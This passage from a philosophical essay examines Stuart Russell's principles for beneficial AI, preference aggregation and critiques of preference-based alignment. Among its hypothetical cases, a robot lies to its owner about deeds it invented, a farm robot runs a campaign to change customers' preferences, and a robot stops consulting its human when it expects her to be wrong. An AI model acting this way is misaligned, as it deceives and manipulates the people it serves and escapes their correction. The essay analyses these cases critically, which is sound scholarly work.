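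Russell also denies that he is relying on any one moral theory. In a note (p. 319), he says that some people would accept a smaller total of well-being to avoid severe inequality, while others would rather that nobody had preferences about inequality. He says his approach has room for all of these views and "doesn't insist that any one of those moral theories is correct". This note is the clearest evidence against the utilitarian reading, because nobody who intended to put forward preference utilitarianism as the true moral theory would have written it. It isn't conclusive, because a machine that adds up people's moral views along with their other preferences is still summing preferences, as a preference utilitarian would, whatever its designer believes.

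Russell leaves open other questions that a utilitarian theory would have to answer. The sum and the average of people's utilities rank options the same way when the number of people is fixed, but not when a decision affects how many people will exist. Harsanyi thought the average gave far better results. Russell suspects that the theory is missing some fundamental axioms (p. 225). He also says that people must work out which moral theory avoids unacceptable consequences before they entrust such decisions to machines (p. 226). This fits badly with his earlier remark that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe. He seems to think that he doesn't have the right moral theory yet, but that developers will eventually need one.

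### Social choice instead of a sum

In more recent work, Russell has treated how to combine preferences as an open problem. Vincent Conitzer, Russell and others argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of voting and other methods of collective decision-making, when people give AI systems conflicting feedback. Much of this theory uses only rankings, which avoids the problem of Cleo's scale. In a majority vote, the beach beats the mountains by two to one, however much one multiplies her utilities.

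Rankings are also hard to combine. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it makes no one a dictator, and it ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that one has to relax the last condition to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes.

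Relaxing it can be illustrated by adding a city trip and staying at home to the three friends' options. Each friend ranks all four, giving 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the fourth. Alice and Bob both put the beach first and the mountains second. If Cleo puts the mountains first and the beach second, the beach wins by 8 points to 7. If she moves the beach to last place, the mountains win by 7 to 6, though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. The points reflect strength of feeling to some extent, but Cleo can also exploit them by lying about the city.

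A convinced preference utilitarian would have little reason to compare voting rules by their properties, except as rough substitutes for maximizing total preference satisfaction. Comparing them this way is more like choosing a constitution, and closer to Gabriel's search for principles that people with different moral views could accept. A paper with many authors may not reflect everything Russell thinks, but this one suggests that he isn't committed to maximizing the total.

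Economists have continued to refine Harsanyi's theorem. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when the Pareto principle is violated only slightly, the resulting rule is still close to a weighted sum. This is reassuring for engineers, whose machines will never satisfy such a principle exactly. But neither this result nor the exact theorem determines Cleo's scale.

Other economists have worked on differences in belief. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes results in which the group's probabilities come from linear pooling, a weighted average of the individuals' probabilities. For the cake, an equal average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs makes red and green equally likely. The bet is then worth $0.5 \times 30 = 15$ to each of them, less than the 20 they get from splitting the cake, so a robot with the pooled belief would split it. Splitting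 the cake protects both from losing everything on a bet they would make only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the color. But Alice and Bob would both have chosen the bet, so a developer who installs the pooled belief overrides a unanimous preference.

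## The objection that preferences are the wrong measure of benefit

The designers of a robot that splits Alice and Bob's cake or carries out their bet assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Harsanyi's theorem, pooled beliefs and common scales are all methods of counting preferences, so they would be of little use if preferences were the wrong measure of benefit. Some philosophers and AI researchers think preferences are the wrong measure, and most of their objections apply even to a machine that serves only one person.

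### The stranger on the train

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the view that a person's life goes better whenever something she wants comes about. Suppose a stranger on a train tells you that he has a disease that will probably kill him. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and doctors later cure him, but you never hear about it. If the view is right, his cure makes your life go better. Parfit found this hard to believe, and suggested that a desire theory of welfare should count only people's desires about their own lives.

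Russell's film test leaves out both the stranger's recovery and the estranged daughter's happiness, but his broader notion of preference includes them.

Russell makes a distinction in *Human Compatible* that helps to describe the case (p. 228). He divides a person's preferences into those about her own "intrinsic well-being", such as shelter and safety, and those about the well-being of others. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are Alice's and Bob's intrinsic well-being, Alice's overall utility is

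$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B,$$

where $C_{AB}$ measures how much she cares about Bob. Suppose Bob is the stranger, $C_{AB}$ is 0.1, and the cure adds 50 to his well-being. Alice's utility rises by 5, while her own well-being stays the same.

This fits Parfit's view of the case but is awkward for Russell's definition of a beneficial machine. Alice's objectives include Bob's cure, so a machine that secretly cured Bob would count as beneficial to her under that definition without adding to her well-being. Russell could deny that the two kinds of preference separate so neatly. He says that whether they do is a matter of considerable dispute.

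### Preferences adapted to deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have little, and no prospect of more, often learn to want little. One of his examples is a wife whose husband has dominated her for so long that she is content with small mercies. If welfare means getting what one prefers, she is doing quite well. Sen thought this was plainly wrong, and proposed judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be.

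He also cited a survey taken in Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, lists adapted preferences among the reasons to doubt that satisfying preferences tracks well-being.

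When a machine serves several people, such preferences can make deprivation worse. Suppose Robbie can pay for one person to go to night school. Leo has always expected to get an education, and going is worth 20 to him. Mina's family told her from childhood that school was not for her, and going is worth 5 to her. Robbie sends Leo, even if Mina would have flourished there and come to value it far more than he does. Mina misses out on school because her family taught her not to expect it.

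### The four preferentist theses

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton extended objections of this kind to AI alignment as a whole. They use the word "preferentist", which they borrowed from the philosophy of welfare, for approaches that treat preferences as the basic material of value, rationality and alignment. They identify four theses:

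1. People behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Being rational means maximizing expected utility, and developers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
3. To be aligned with one person, an AI system should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. To be aligned with several people, it should maximize the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

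They describe these as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

Russell rejects most of the first thesis. He says that people are very far from rational (p. 232). They mostly follow small routines, so someone typing a sentence never considers burning down the house for the insurance money (pp. 233–234). But he keeps the idea that people have underlying preferences that a utility function can represent, at least approximately.

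Russell accepts the second thesis. He defines a perfectly rational entity as one that maximizes the expected satisfaction of its preferences over all the future lives it could lead (p. 232), and the robot in an assistance game maximizes an expected payoff. The third thesis is his first principle applied to one person. His support for the fourth is provisional, since he proposed adding up utilities in 2019 and had turned to social choice theory by 2024.

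Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mistakenly cite Russell as someone who would align machines with self-regarding preferences, meaning preferences about what is best for oneself alone. Russell says that people's preferences "certainly extend to the well-being of others" (p. 227), which is why the stranger on the train is a problem for him.

### What 94 alignment papers assume

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a study led from Google Research, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They started from four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback or training them to be helpful and harmless. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, ranked them by number of citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94.

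Five co-authors annotated the papers. Two of them read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The questions included whether the paper defined values, whether it treated values as preferences revealed by choices or as principles, and whether it used utility maximization. Each question had two possible answers, plus "not applicable".

They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82 percent used preferences to represent values, and 9 percent relied on principles. They also found that 87 percent used utility maximization, openly or implicitly, and 91 percent did not say which group's values they meant.

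The sample probably exaggerates how common preferentism is. Three of the four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback, and researchers who cite them are likely to use similar methods. The annotators were also open critics of preferentism. They report agreeing about 85 percent of the time, but their figures for individual questions average about 70 percent. Agreement was 85.5 percent on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, so that result is fairly reliable. Agreement was only 51 percent on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so their finding that 53 percent of papers treated them as fixed means little.

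The objection also applies more strongly to these papers than to Russell. In the usual training method, a rater sees two chatbot responses and picks the better one. That choice is much narrower than a ranking of whole future lives, so a developer who calls it a human value assumes more than Russell does.

### The reasons behind preferences

In decision theory, a preference orders two options but leaves out why someone prefers one to the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people usually have reasons for their preferences, and that they state them with concepts such as "honest", "funny" and "healthy". Philosophers call these concepts thick because they both describe and evaluate a thing. In their model, a person evaluates the options under each concept, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Her preferences result from this weighing, so they are not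 basic.

Suppose Harriet and her colleague Tom both prefer the train to the plane. Harriet is worried about carbon emissions, while Tom is afraid of flying. A robot that knows only their rankings can't tell which of them would be happy to take an electric plane, because that depends on their reasons.

Russell could accept all of this. He wants machines to work backward from behavior to "deep underlying preferences" (p. 233), and a machine that succeeded would learn that Harriet cares about emissions. So far, the argument shows only that machines have to understand people's reasons in order to predict their preferences.

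Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that preferences can be proxies for people's values but should not be what an AI system aims to satisfy. This doesn't follow merely from people constructing their preferences out of reasons. Similarly, a price results from supply and demand, but it is still what a buyer has to pay. The stronger conclusion needs cases where someone's preferences differ from what she has good reason to want. The wife in Sen's example is such a case, because she would have found plenty of reasons to want more if she had been free to consider what her life could be like.

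### Choices with no best option

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent between them.

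One can tell such a gap from indifference by slightly improving one of the options. Let $S$ be staying, $M$ moving, and $S^+$ staying with an extra \$100 a year. If she were indifferent between $S$ and $M$, a utility function would give

$$u(S^+) > u(S) = u(M),$$

so the \$100 would settle the matter. For many people it wouldn't. In that case, no utility function can represent their preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem excludes this possibility by assuming completeness, the axiom that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

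The usual defense of completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Someone might trade $S^+$ for $M$, since she doesn't prefer $S^+$, then trade $M$ for $S$ for the same reason, and end up \$100 a year worse off than she started. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have replied that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Such gaps also seem common. Li mentions two experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

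Russell's film test doesn't allow for gaps in a person's preferences, because it assumes that the viewer either prefers one of the two lives or is indifferent between them. A robot built on this assumption might steer someone toward one country even though she had no preference for it.

### Chang's objection and proposal

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that options like these are still comparable. In an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she gave the example of two very different desserts. Neither is better, but it doesn't seem right to choose by flipping a coin, which would be fine if they were equally good. Chang says they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

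Chang thinks developers make two basic mistakes in designing AI. One is to leave out this relation. The other, she explains in *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), a workshop draft, is to assume that a machine can achieve something valuable by pursuing a measurable stand-in for it. Amazon, for example, wanted a program that would find the best job candidates, but built one that looked for people similar to those the company had already hired. Most of them were men, so the program marked down women. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a talk Chang gave on both mistakes in February 2025.

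Chang also objects to preferences directly, with the example of Adam, an unapologetic narcissist. Even with his factual errors corrected, his logic repaired and his imagination improved, Adam might still care only about himself, and his preferences would then not reflect human values. One could also require him to respond properly to human values, but then those values are what make his preferences acceptable.

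Chang finds assistance games the most interesting attempt in machine learning to give a machine the right purpose, but she worries that the machine will at some point treat its learning as finished when it has learned the wrong thing, which can happen, as with Robbie and the 12-cent paperclips. She also thinks that assistance games, like other current designs, rely on stand-ins. This second criticism is less fair to Russell, whose robot treats behavior as evidence of what Harriet wants and doesn't try to maximize the behavior itself. It applies to him only if satisfying preferences is itself a stand-in for what is valuable, which is the point in dispute.

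Her alternative is a design that takes judgments about value as its input, uses different algorithms for different kinds of choice, and passes hard choices to people. Suppose a hiring program finds that two candidates, Arun and Bing, are on a par. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The hiring committee can *commit* to productivity, in which case the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead and uses the new weight for later candidates. The committee can also *drift*, hiring Arun without taking a stand on what matters more, in which case the program records the choice and leaves the weights unchanged.

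This is a difficulty for Russell's third principle because the committee hires Arun in both cases. A machine that inferred a general preference for productive people would be right in one case and wrong in the other. It could ask the committee which case applied, since Russell counts what people say as behavior. But Chang also thinks that committing to an option adds value to it, so even a perfect prediction of the commitment can't replace the commitment itself. If she is right, a machine that tries to predict which life you would prefer will sometimes have no preference to predict until you decide.

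Chang's proposal is still a sketch, which she is developing with a British government research grant, according to *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law. Its main weakness is that somebody has to supply the judgments about value. Chang rejects Adam's preferences because they don't reflect human values, but Adam would presumably favor his own judgments, so developers would still need a way to decide whose judgments reflect those values.

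### Standards for social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that developers should align each AI system with standards suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, helps her think through hard choices without making them for her, and refuses to harm others on her behalf.

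They think developers already do something like this under another name. Raters who compare a chatbot's responses often judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would like to receive themselves, so their answers are evidence of how well the chatbot meets a standard.

The proposal handles both the Somalia problem and the delayed plane well. Robbie's makers could not solve both just by giving Harriet's preferences more weight. Someone who employs a cook can expect him to make dinner even though people elsewhere need help more, but she can't expect him to sabotage a plane.

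The objection also allows some use of assistance games. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system can learn and maximize a reward function in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh everything on one scale. The builders' assistant in Minecraft would be a good example of such a system.

But people can define a role badly. There are standards for being a good censor, and in some societies a good household servant would report a wife's movements to her husband. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, much as Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral views could accept. Where people can't agree, developers could use the standards those people would agree to under fair conditions.

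Adapted preferences are a problem for this proposal too. The wife in Sen's example might sincerely agree to a standard under which the household robot obeys her husband. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that her agreement isn't fair because she agreed from a weak position. That seems right, but it depends on a judgment about what she is entitled to, which can't be derived from her preferences or her agreement.

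### How the objection depends on the reading

If Russell is only defining "beneficial", these cases show that his meaning differs noticeably from the ordinary one. He would have to say that you benefit when the stranger is cured without your knowledge, and that a machine benefits the wife in Sen's example by keeping her life as it is. This doesn't refute a stipulated definition, but it makes inferring "good for people" from "beneficial in Russell's sense" more misleading.

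The cases count against a design policy only if they lead to bad results. The stranger poses no problem for a robot that serves only Alice, since she would be delighted to have it help him. A problem arises when a machine adds up many people's utilities. Suppose it has one dose of a drug and two patients, each of whom would gain 50 in well-being. One of them has told his story online, and 10,000 readers each give his well-being a weight of 0.001 in their own utility. If he recovered, each reader's utility would rise by 0.05, for a total of 500. The machine therefore scores his recovery at 550 and the other patient's at 50, although their need is the same.

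Developers could avoid this by counting only each person's own well-being, and they could help Mina by guaranteeing everyone a basic education. But they would then have to change the wording of the first principle, which makes satisfying preferences the machine's *only* objective. Someone who defends the principles as a policy can accept this fairly easily, because engineers expect to revise their designs.

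A theory of welfare is much more vulnerable to these cases. The case of the stranger refutes the theory that satisfying any of your preferences is good for you. Parfit's restriction to preferences about your own life avoids that case but not Sen's, because the wife's preferences are about her own life. Defenders could restrict the theory further, to preferences that deprivation hasn't distorted. But to say which preferences are distorted, they would need some idea of what a person in better conditions ought to want, which would take them partway to an objective-list theory.

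### Russell's replies

Russell first replies that he uses "preference" very broadly. This answers the charges that he reduces values to consumer tastes and that he considers only what people want for themselves. If Harriet values honesty, a machine that satisfies her preferences will take that into account too. But the reply makes the example of the stranger on the train a bigger problem, because a broader notion of preference includes more things that have no effect on a person's life. The reply also doesn't help the wife in Sen's example, who may have adapted her preferences about everything.

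He can also point out that he doesn't equate preferences with choices. He says simple choices between incompletely described options are evidence of preferences but do not constitute them (p. 236). This is a good answer to critics who take him to rely on revealed preferences, and it covers some cases of deprivation. For example, a wife may say she is content because she is afraid of her husband, or because she has never heard of anyone living differently, and a machine that understood this would not take her at her word.

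The difficult case is a wife who has seen both films, understands them perfectly, and still prefers the life she has. Russell says that the answer to the film test depends on "who you are now" (p. 237), and years of domination have made her who she is now. He might say that she has a deeper preference for freedom, because she would have chosen it if she had grown up free. But a woman who had grown up free would be a very different person, and it isn't clear why that woman's choices should count as evidence of what the wife prefers.

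Russell's third reply is that the machine is uncertain about what people prefer. He thinks that people can also be uncertain, or even wrong, about their own preferences. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, may not know whether they would like it, or may guess wrong (pp. 235–237). An uncertain machine wouldn't assume that Mina has no use for school, and might suggest that she try a class for a week. This would prevent a good deal of harm in practice.

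Uncertainty is less helpful with hard choices. When a school leaver can't choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner, Russell attributes this to uncertainty about her own preferences, the consequences and the world (p. 236). Chang replies that you can taste two teas, know exactly how each tastes to you, and still find neither better, even if someone slightly improves one. A robot that mistook this for uncertainty would keep trying to find out which tea you prefer, when you don't prefer either.

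This kind of uncertainty also does not extend to whether satisfying preferences is good for people. If Robbie became sure that Sen's wife preferred her present life, he would have no doubts left. A designer could instead make him pursue what is good for her and treat her preferences only as evidence of it. But an assistance game assumes that the human knows the payoff parameter $\theta$, and nobody knows for certain what is good for her. Her instructions would also be less reliable evidence of Robbie's new goal, so he would have less reason to follow them. As in the hotel example, he would stop consulting her if he expected her to be wrong often enough, and people are often wrong about what is good for them.

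Even if preferences are a poor measure of benefit, a machine that serves them has more reason to let people stop it than one that pursues its own estimate of what is good for them. This is Russell's best answer to the objection, but it works only if the principles are a design policy.

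## Cases where satisfying preferences and doing good seem to come apart

A machine that lets Harriet stop it whenever she likes is fairly safe for her, but it may still be dangerous for someone she wants to hurt or an animal she never thinks about. It may even be dangerous for Harriet if it can change what she wants. Russell discusses all of these cases in *Human Compatible*. His answers are good evidence of whether he is proposing a definition, a design policy or preference utilitarianism, because the three have different implications in each case.

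### The sadistic owner

Russell thinks an owner who doesn't care about other people is bad enough, but that one who wants them to suffer is "far worse" (p. 216). A robot that served this Harriet would look for ways to harm people for her pleasure, legally or without being detected. It would then have to tell her what it had done so that she could enjoy it.

Robbie could report invented evil deeds to Harriet instead of committing real ones. She would be just as pleased, and nobody would get hurt. By Russell's film test she would lose nothing. But Robbie would be lying to his owner, and he would not be satisfying her preference in Russell's broad sense, because this Harriet wants people to suffer, not just to hear that they have.

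If "beneficial" is only a defined term, a robot that hurts Harriet's colleague Tom for her pleasure is beneficial to her and harmful to him. Calling it beneficial to her does not imply that anyone should build it.

A preference utilitarian has to say more, because she adds Harriet's pleasure to Tom's pain. Russell's formula for caring (p. 228), in which Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a caring factor times Bob's, also covers sadism. A sadist has a negative caring factor, which Russell calls "negative altruism". If Robbie maximizes the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, he maximizes

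$$(1 + C_{BA})\,w_A + (1 + C_{AB})\,w_B.$$

Bob's well-being therefore has a weight of $1 + C_{AB}$. The 1 comes from Bob's interest in his own life, and $C_{AB}$ from Alice's attitude to him. If $C_{AB}$ is −0.5, Bob counts for half as much as he would if Alice were indifferent to him. If $C_{AB}$ is below −1, his weight is negative, and Robbie will make him worse off whenever he can do so without making Alice worse off.

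The formula also favors selfish people over kind ones. If Bob cares about Alice and she doesn't care about him, her well-being gets the larger weight. Russell accepts this (p. 229) because in the model Bob would be at peace with the outcome. He says readers who find that unrealistic should imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter.

### Whether the victims outweigh the sadist

A utilitarian might reply that no special rule against sadism is needed, because victims lose more than sadists gain. This is often true. Suppose forwarding Tom's embarrassing message to the whole office would lower his well-being by 40, and Harriet's caring factor toward him is −0.5. Harriet would gain 20, so total well-being would fall by 20, and Robbie does not forward the message.

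Now suppose the office has 60 other people who mildly dislike Tom, each with a caring factor of −0.02. Each of them gains only 0.8 from his humiliation, but together they gain 48. Adding Harriet's 20 brings the total gain to 68, which exceeds Tom's loss of 40. Robbie therefore forwards the message, even if nobody except Harriet is especially cruel.

Russell might reply, as he did about killing people for their organs, that such a policy would make everyone insecure. It would if anyone in the office could be next. But if Tom belongs to a minority the others will never join, they know they are safe, so the reply fails.

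### Excluding hostile preferences

Harsanyi proposed ignoring preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Russell is sympathetic and says it seems reasonable here for designers to put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" (p. 229). If Robbie sets Harriet's and her colleagues' negative caring factors to zero, Tom's weight goes back to 1 and the message stays private.

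Someone who reads the principles as a design policy could try to justify this without a moral premise. Most people fear being a victim more than they want to have one, so they would gain from a rule that no robot may hurt one person for another's pleasure. This is a good argument for people who could end up on either side, but it gives Tom's colleagues no reason to agree, because they know they outnumber him. The rule is also narrower than Harsanyi's. A robot rescuing several people could still leave Tom until last because Harriet would enjoy that.

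Another possible justification is that preferences about other people count some interests twice. Tom's well-being should count once, for Tom, whatever his colleagues feel about it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized utilitarianism on similar grounds in the 1970s. This argument doesn't depend on any judgment about cruelty, but it excludes kind preferences along with malicious ones. Harriet's wish for her daughter to be happy would count for nothing, and so would the preferences behind the life of self-denial that Russell calls perfectly rational. Harsanyi and Russell want to drop the cruel preferences and keep the kind ones. The two differ only by a minus sign in the formula, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside it.

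Harsanyi's own reason is openly moral. He wrote that "no amount of goodwill to individual X" could morally oblige him to assist X in hurting somebody else. He seems to mean that we should satisfy people's preferences out of goodwill toward them. This view is plausible, but it makes goodwill more basic than preferences.

The exclusion also conflicts with a premise of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, that an option is better if everybody prefers it. Suppose Alice and Bob hate each other, each with a caring factor of −2, and a machine can give them both a well-being of 10 or both a well-being of 5. Each has a utility of $10 - 2 \times 10 = -10$ in the first case and $5 - 2 \times 5 = -5$ in the second, so both prefer the option that makes them both worse off. A machine that ignores malice will choose 10, against the wishes of both. Most people would say it had done the right thing, but not because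 it had satisfied Alice's and Bob's preferences. Harsanyi could apply the theorem only to the preferences that remain after the exclusion, but he would first need a moral judgment about which preferences to exclude.

Russell chose a candid metaphor, since putting a thumb on the scales is how a shopkeeper cheats. Nine pages earlier, he said that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences should be. A designer who ignores malice hasn't told anyone to stop being malicious, but she has decided which preferences a machine will act on, and Russell thinks this is reasonable. A consistent preference utilitarian would give malicious preferences the same weight as others. Someone who offers the principles as a policy can exclude them with little awkwardness, as long as she admits that the exclusion rests on a moral premise.

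### Envy and pride

Russell is more hesitant about envy. He thinks negative altruism comes less often from sadism than from envy and what he calls pride, meaning pleasure in being better off than someone else (p. 230). He repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

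Many people want things partly because others don't have them. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, and Russell's examples include cars, accents and Olympic medals. If Alice moves up in a ranking, someone else must move down. Robots competing for positional goods on their owners' behalf could therefore waste much effort without improving the average position. This gives developers a practical reason to discount pride and envy, whether or not either is wicked.

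Russell considers giving them little or no weight and then describes some difficulties (p. 231). They may be essential for self-esteem, and they are hard to separate from caring. A small calculation shows how hard. Let $c$ be how much Alice cares about Bob, and $e$ how much she minds each unit by which he is better off than she is. Her utility is

$$U_A = w_A + c\,w_B - e\,(w_B - w_A) = (1+e)\,w_A + (c-e)\,w_B.$$

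Alice's choices about how to divide things between herself and Bob depend only on the ratio $(c-e)/(1+e)$, where $c$ is how much she cares about Bob and $e$ is how much she envies him. Suppose one Alice has $c = 0.8$ and $e = 0.5$, and another has $c = 0.2$ and $e = 0$. The ratio is 0.2 for both, so they choose alike. A robot designed to ignore envy has to use $c = 0.8$ for the first and $c = 0.2$ for the second, but it can't tell them apart by watching these choices.

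It might find out in other ways, for example by asking her. But it would then be considering her reasons as well as her ranking of outcomes, and its designers would have to decide which reasons to disregard. The right choice isn't obvious even when they know the reasons. A nurse who earns less than a colleague for the same work may object to the difference itself, and not just to her low pay. The formula represents her sense of justice in the same way as envy. Russell wants to leave room for people who would give up some total well-being to avoid severe inequality, so he can't delete every term of this kind.

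### Hens and the missing 1

Even if everyone else ignores Tom, his well-being has a weight of 1, because his own preferences count. Under the first principle, a hen's own preferences don't count. Her well-being matters only as much as people care about it, so its weight is the sum of their caring factors.

Russell calls it "a question worthy of debate" whether the first principle should include animals' preferences, but he doubts that the answer will much affect the path of AI (p. 174). His main argument is that machines should not care more about animals than people do, but he also gives two reasons for hope (p. 175). Shortsighted decisions that go against people's own interests often hurt animals too, and a less shortsighted machine would help people avoid them. If people come to care much more about animals, the machines will adapt.

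Satisfying human preferences may still conflict with doing good, even when nobody is shortsighted. Suppose a robot manages a farm with 1,000 caged hens, each with a well-being of −2. Moving them to a barn would raise this to 0, but the higher price of eggs would reduce the customers' well-being by 300 in total. The customers care about the hens, with caring factors that add up to 0.1 per hen, so the move would also give them a gain of $0.1 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 200$. This is less than their loss, so the robot keeps the cages. If it also counted the hens' well-being directly, the gain would rise by 2,000 and it would build the barn.

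People's concern for others is also very uneven. If 100 million people each give a famous panda a caring factor of one millionth, the panda's well-being has a weight of 100, while the well-being of a person whom nobody else cares about has a weight of 1.

### The charge of speciesism

A commenter on *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's book on a forum for effective altruists, called the first principle speciesist, meaning that it gives some beings' interests less weight merely because of their species. The commenter considered the reply that Russell is advising humans, who should maximize their own preferences, but rejected it because maximizing one's own preferences is very different from maximizing everybody's. This is a good point, because the first principle already requires Harriet to accept a machine that counts the preferences of billions of strangers. A defender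 therefore can't exclude hens merely by saying that she has no reason to consider anyone's preferences but her own.

Another commenter found "human-compatible" an unfortunate phrase but thought people have to start from human values, because they have nowhere else to look for a standard of fairness. By that standard, they might have to ensure that all beings have a good life. But if cats' deepest preference turned out to be torturing all other species forever, the commenter would not give it equal weight. Including animals therefore doesn't remove the need to exclude hostile preferences.

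Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replied to Russell's argument while criticizing a related proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think. Moret asks us to imagine a machine that does this only for men, or only for the chief executive of the company that built it. After enough reflection, those men or that executive might care about everybody else as much as themselves, but they might not, and few of the people left out would take that chance. Animals face the same risk if a machine considers only what humans want. Moret thinks their risk is greater, because people tend to care more about those like them, and because factory farming is evidence of how people treat animals in their power. He allows that other reasons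 could outweigh these.

The analogy also weakens Russell's argument against machines that care more about animals than people do. Most people care much less about a stranger in Somalia than about their own dinner, but Russell starts by treating everyone equally. If machines may care more about strangers than most people do, it isn't clear why they may not also care more about hens. Russell could answer that humanity as a whole cares about people in Somalia, since they are part of it. But this assumes that humanity is the right group to consult, which his critics deny.

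The philosopher Peter Singer and his co-authors ask for less than Moret did. In Tse, Moret and colleagues' *AI Alignment* (2025), they argue that people should prevent harm to animals when this doesn't require significant sacrifice, and that developers therefore have strong moral reasons to give AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare. In a 2026 reply to critics, listed on the philosophy site PhilPeople, they explained that they had asked only for "basic" concern for pragmatic reasons, not on principle.

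On the definitional reading, Russell can easily answer all these critics, because defining a kind of benefit to humans doesn't imply that nobody else matters.

A defender of the policy can say that people are building these machines for their own purposes, much as they build bridges for cars and not for deer. But this reply leaves hens with no way to get their interests counted. They can't buy robots, vote for better ones or retaliate against bad ones, and they can't take part in Gabriel's search for principles that free and equal people could accept. The villagers downriver from the town of loyal robots could at least get a vote one day. The defender also can't say that it is impossible to learn what hens want, because animal welfare scientists measure how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest. This is the kind of evidence that machines would use to learn what humans want under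 the third principle.

Preference utilitarians have the most trouble with the charge. Singer defended preference utilitarianism for much of his career, and he counted animals' preferences because he saw no more reason to discount preferences for species than for race. Russell says that people are "utility monsters" relative to rats, with far more intense experiences, and that this is why they give rats' preferences little attention (p. 223). That would justify giving rats' preferences a small weight, but not one that depends entirely on how people feel about rats. If the first principle were preference utilitarianism, the word "human" in it would be a mistake. Russell defends the word, which suggests that he is thinking about what people should build for themselves.

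### Changing what people want

A machine could change people's preferences, whereas Russell's promise that machines will adapt if people come to care more about animals assumes that people change their minds first. For example, the robot on the farm could take a third option and run a publicity campaign to persuade customers that hens don't matter. Suppose this costs the customers 50. Afterward the cages bother nobody, so the total cost is 50, compared with 200 for keeping the cages without a campaign and 300 for building the barn. The campaign leaves the customers content but removes the hens' only protection, which was the customers' concern for them.

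This is why Russell says that the plasticity of human preferences "presents a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI" (p. 189). If benefit is measured by preferences and a machine can change them, it can score better without doing anything that people originally wanted. In a proof, the value $V_H$ of the machine's behavior would depend on people's preferences, which that behavior would also affect.

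Russell distinguishes a preference change from a preference update, in which someone learns more about what she already prefers, as when she first tastes durian (p. 241). Updates are fairly harmless. A change is more like the effect of a drug, and he sees two problems with it (p. 242). First, it isn't clear whether the earlier or the later preferences should decide. People's views about end-of-life treatment, for example, often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. Second, it is hard to see why a rational person who prefers A to B would choose to do something that she knows will make her prefer B.

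Russell's best-known example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing and told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. The sailors were right to follow his earlier instructions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes a similar case. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order her some fast food. It is less clear what the assistant should do, because Alice may have changed her mind, whereas Ulysses was bewitched.

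Russell argues that as preferences change between generations, machines should serve the current preferences of current people, so that nobody has to live by the values of the machines' designers or of ancient Romans who enjoyed gladiator fights (pp. 240–241). But this gives a machine no guidance on how far it may shape the preferences people will have next year.

### Eight ways to choose a self

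Carroll and colleagues studied the problem mathematically. In an ordinary model of a decision problem, one reward function scores every action. In theirs, the score depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI can affect it. The probability of the next situation and the next state of mind is

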